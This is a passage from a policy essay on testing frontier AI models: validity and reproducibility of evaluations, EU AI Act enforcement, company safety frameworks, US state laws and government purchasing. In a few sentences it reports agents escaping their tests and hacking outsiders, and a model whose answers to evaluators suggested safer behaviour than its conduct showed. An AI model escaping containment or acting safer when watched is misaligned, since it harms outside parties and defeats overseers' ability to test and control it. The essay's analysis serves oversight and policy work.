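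External validity means that a test result is a good guide to what the model would do outside the test. An agent might complete 37.5% of tasks on small, unmonitored practice networks but do much worse against a bank with a security team. A test can also understate the risk, as it did when Mythos 5's answers to UK AISI suggested safer behavior than its conduct showed.

Reproducibility means that other people can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. A second laboratory that gets 36% in the example has roughly reproduced the score, even if the agent succeeded at different tasks.

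These qualities correspond to two conditions for a usable protocol, that its results are reproducible and that it measures what it is meant to measure. The two conditions can conflict. For example, cutting an agent off from the internet makes its runs easier to reproduce but less like a real attack. A developer could report tests with and without internet access, but running both would cost more.

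The code also requires a company that signs it to define in advance which level of risk it will accept, and not to release a model whose risks are unacceptable. But each company chooses its own level and runs many of the tests itself, although the code calls for independent outside evaluators in many cases. Two developers could therefore use different tests and limits and both comply, as could two makers of X-ray software whose update plans the FDA had approved separately.

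Developers report their evaluations to the Commission's AI Office, while the public may see only a summary. The AI Office is therefore unusually well placed to compare how several companies test for the same risk. It could turn private evaluations into shared protocols by publishing the best methods without the companies' results, though the code does not require it to.

### What the Commission can do with a result

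Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the provider to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Under European law, a test result could therefore lead to the withdrawal of a model, which the American order doesn't provide for. There is no public case of such a withdrawal yet.

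The first formal investigations may concern how companies run tests. On 4 December 2026, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month. Both had disclosed that agents escaped their tests and hacked outsiders. The Next Web, citing Euronews, reported that by mid-October the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models.

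Some lawyers argue that the AI Act doesn't cover this conduct, because the Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. A company could therefore argue that an escape during internal testing of an unreleased model falls outside the Act, whatever damage it caused.

The Act itself contains two replies. First, the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, although that phrase refers to planned trials outside a laboratory and may not fit an accidental escape. Second, providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks from developing them, as well as from selling or using them, and this duty would mean little if everything before a sale were excluded. The exclusion is also harder to invoke if the model in the test was already on sale.

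If the exemption applies, the Commission has little power over tests that can harm outsiders. If it doesn't, companies could make tests less realistic or disclose fewer accidents, either of which would make the protocols worse. The Commission could encourage disclosure by reducing fines for companies that report accidents promptly.

### Company rules, state laws and purchasing

Most decisions to release a model still rest on the developer's own rules. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets levels of dangerous capability. If a model reaches the "high" level, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it, and the company's leaders decide whether the safeguards are adequate. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has also tied stronger protections to dangerous capabilities.

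In 2025 Anthropic added protections against biological misuse to Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI did the same for ChatGPT Agent, because their own evaluations could not rule out a dangerous level of capability. The companies' rules required caution until a test gave good evidence of safety. This was a sensible way to handle uncertainty, and it affected releases. But the companies made the decisions, and neither presented a government score as the reason.

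Joint tests have led both companies to fix their products, but neither has said that a government finding made it delay or cancel a launch. Either may have done so privately, and outsiders would see little evidence of a cancelled launch.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise those assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. New York's RAISE Act, a similar law, is due to take effect in January 2027. Neither law sets a common test or makes a release depend on a government score. They are useful for developing protocols mainly because they let outsiders compare what companies say they do.

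Even these duties may not last. In December 2025 Trump signed an order meant to pre-empt or penalise state AI regulation that his administration considers burdensome, according to the law firm DWT (2025). The firm expected states to challenge any concrete steps, and an executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself.

Purchasing looks like an easier way to give a test consequences, because a government needs no new law to set conditions on what it buys. An agency could require a minimum score on a named protocol, which would give every company that wanted the contract a reason to run it. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 calls for AI systems in national security work to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, according to the Congressional Research Service. Each of those qualities could become a test with a pass mark, but no published protocol yet defines such a test for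 buyers.

The best-known purchasing dispute arose from a disagreement over the terms on which Anthropic would supply AI for classified systems, not from test results. The defence department has been fighting in court to designate the company a "supply chain risk". Restrictions on Chinese models aren't a clear example of governments acting on test results either. Texas banned DeepSeek's app from government devices in January 2025, eight months before the US centre published its evaluation of the company's models.

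No public record shows that a government test result changed a release or a purchase. Fable 5 is the closest case, but nobody can separate the test's effect from the effects of the new classifier and the promises.

### Forbearance without a licence

An American developer doesn't need the government's permission to release a model, so there is usually no rule to relax. If Congress or an agency decides not to write a rule, that isn't forbearance.

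The export controls are a partial exception. Between 26 and 30 June, the government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 while the restrictions on other users remained. This resembles a sandbox permission in that it was granted to one firm on conditions. However, a bank in a sandbox gets relief from a rule that also binds its competitors, while Anthropic got relief from a restriction that the government had imposed only two weeks earlier and aimed at Anthropic's own models.

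The case is clearer in Europe, where the Commission must take into account a company's commitments under the code of practice when it sets a fine. A company that signed the code could therefore pay less than one that didn't for the same breach. This is leniency more than forbearance, since the rule still applies. The lower fine would also reward the company's commitments, whatever its test results.

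Developers who rarely need a waiver do get expert help from joint tests, and they might also hope for four other benefits.

The first is official credit. Anthropic quoted the US centre's favourable view of its safeguards in the post announcing that Fable 5 would return. Customers may well find that reassuring, but they can't check it because the centre has stopped publishing such assessments. There is no good evidence of how much this credit is worth in sales.

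Developers can also influence the tests, because under Executive Order 14409 the government designs the voluntary framework with them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, visited the White House shortly before the August meetings to discuss details of the tests, and Anthropic has offered to contribute evaluations and tools. This is strong evidence of access, but while the framework is secret, it is impossible to tell whether the companies made the tests easier. They may have improved them, since they know their models' weaknesses. Smaller developers and academics had no comparable chance to comment.

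Early partner status mostly benefits organisations other than the developer. A bank that gets a powerful hacking model before criminals do can find and repair its own weaknesses first. The developer gains early customers and some goodwill, but reaches the wider market later. Altman called the limited preview of GPT-5.6 "bad news", so he evidently did not see it as a reward. Early access could become a more valuable favour if officials steered it towards allies. The Center for American Progress imagines only one political party getting access before an election, but gives no evidence that anything like this has happened.

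The evidence that taking part in testing leads to lighter rules is the weakest. Anthropic had shared models with government testers for nearly two years when the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5. OpenAI had cooperated for just as long and still had to launch in stages. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reports that Meta had not signed a testing agreement by late June, when the White House was publicly urging it to. There is no public sign that the government had restricted Meta's models more than its competitors' for not signing. Taking part might still protect a developer from worse treatment, but three companies are too few to show it, and their models differed.

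California's law contains one way to offer lighter rules openly. The state can accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of its own requirements for reporting serious incidents, if the federal version is at least roughly as strict. A developer that followed the federal version would then write one set of reports instead of two. California would need a published federal text to use this option, but the White House's framework is still secret.
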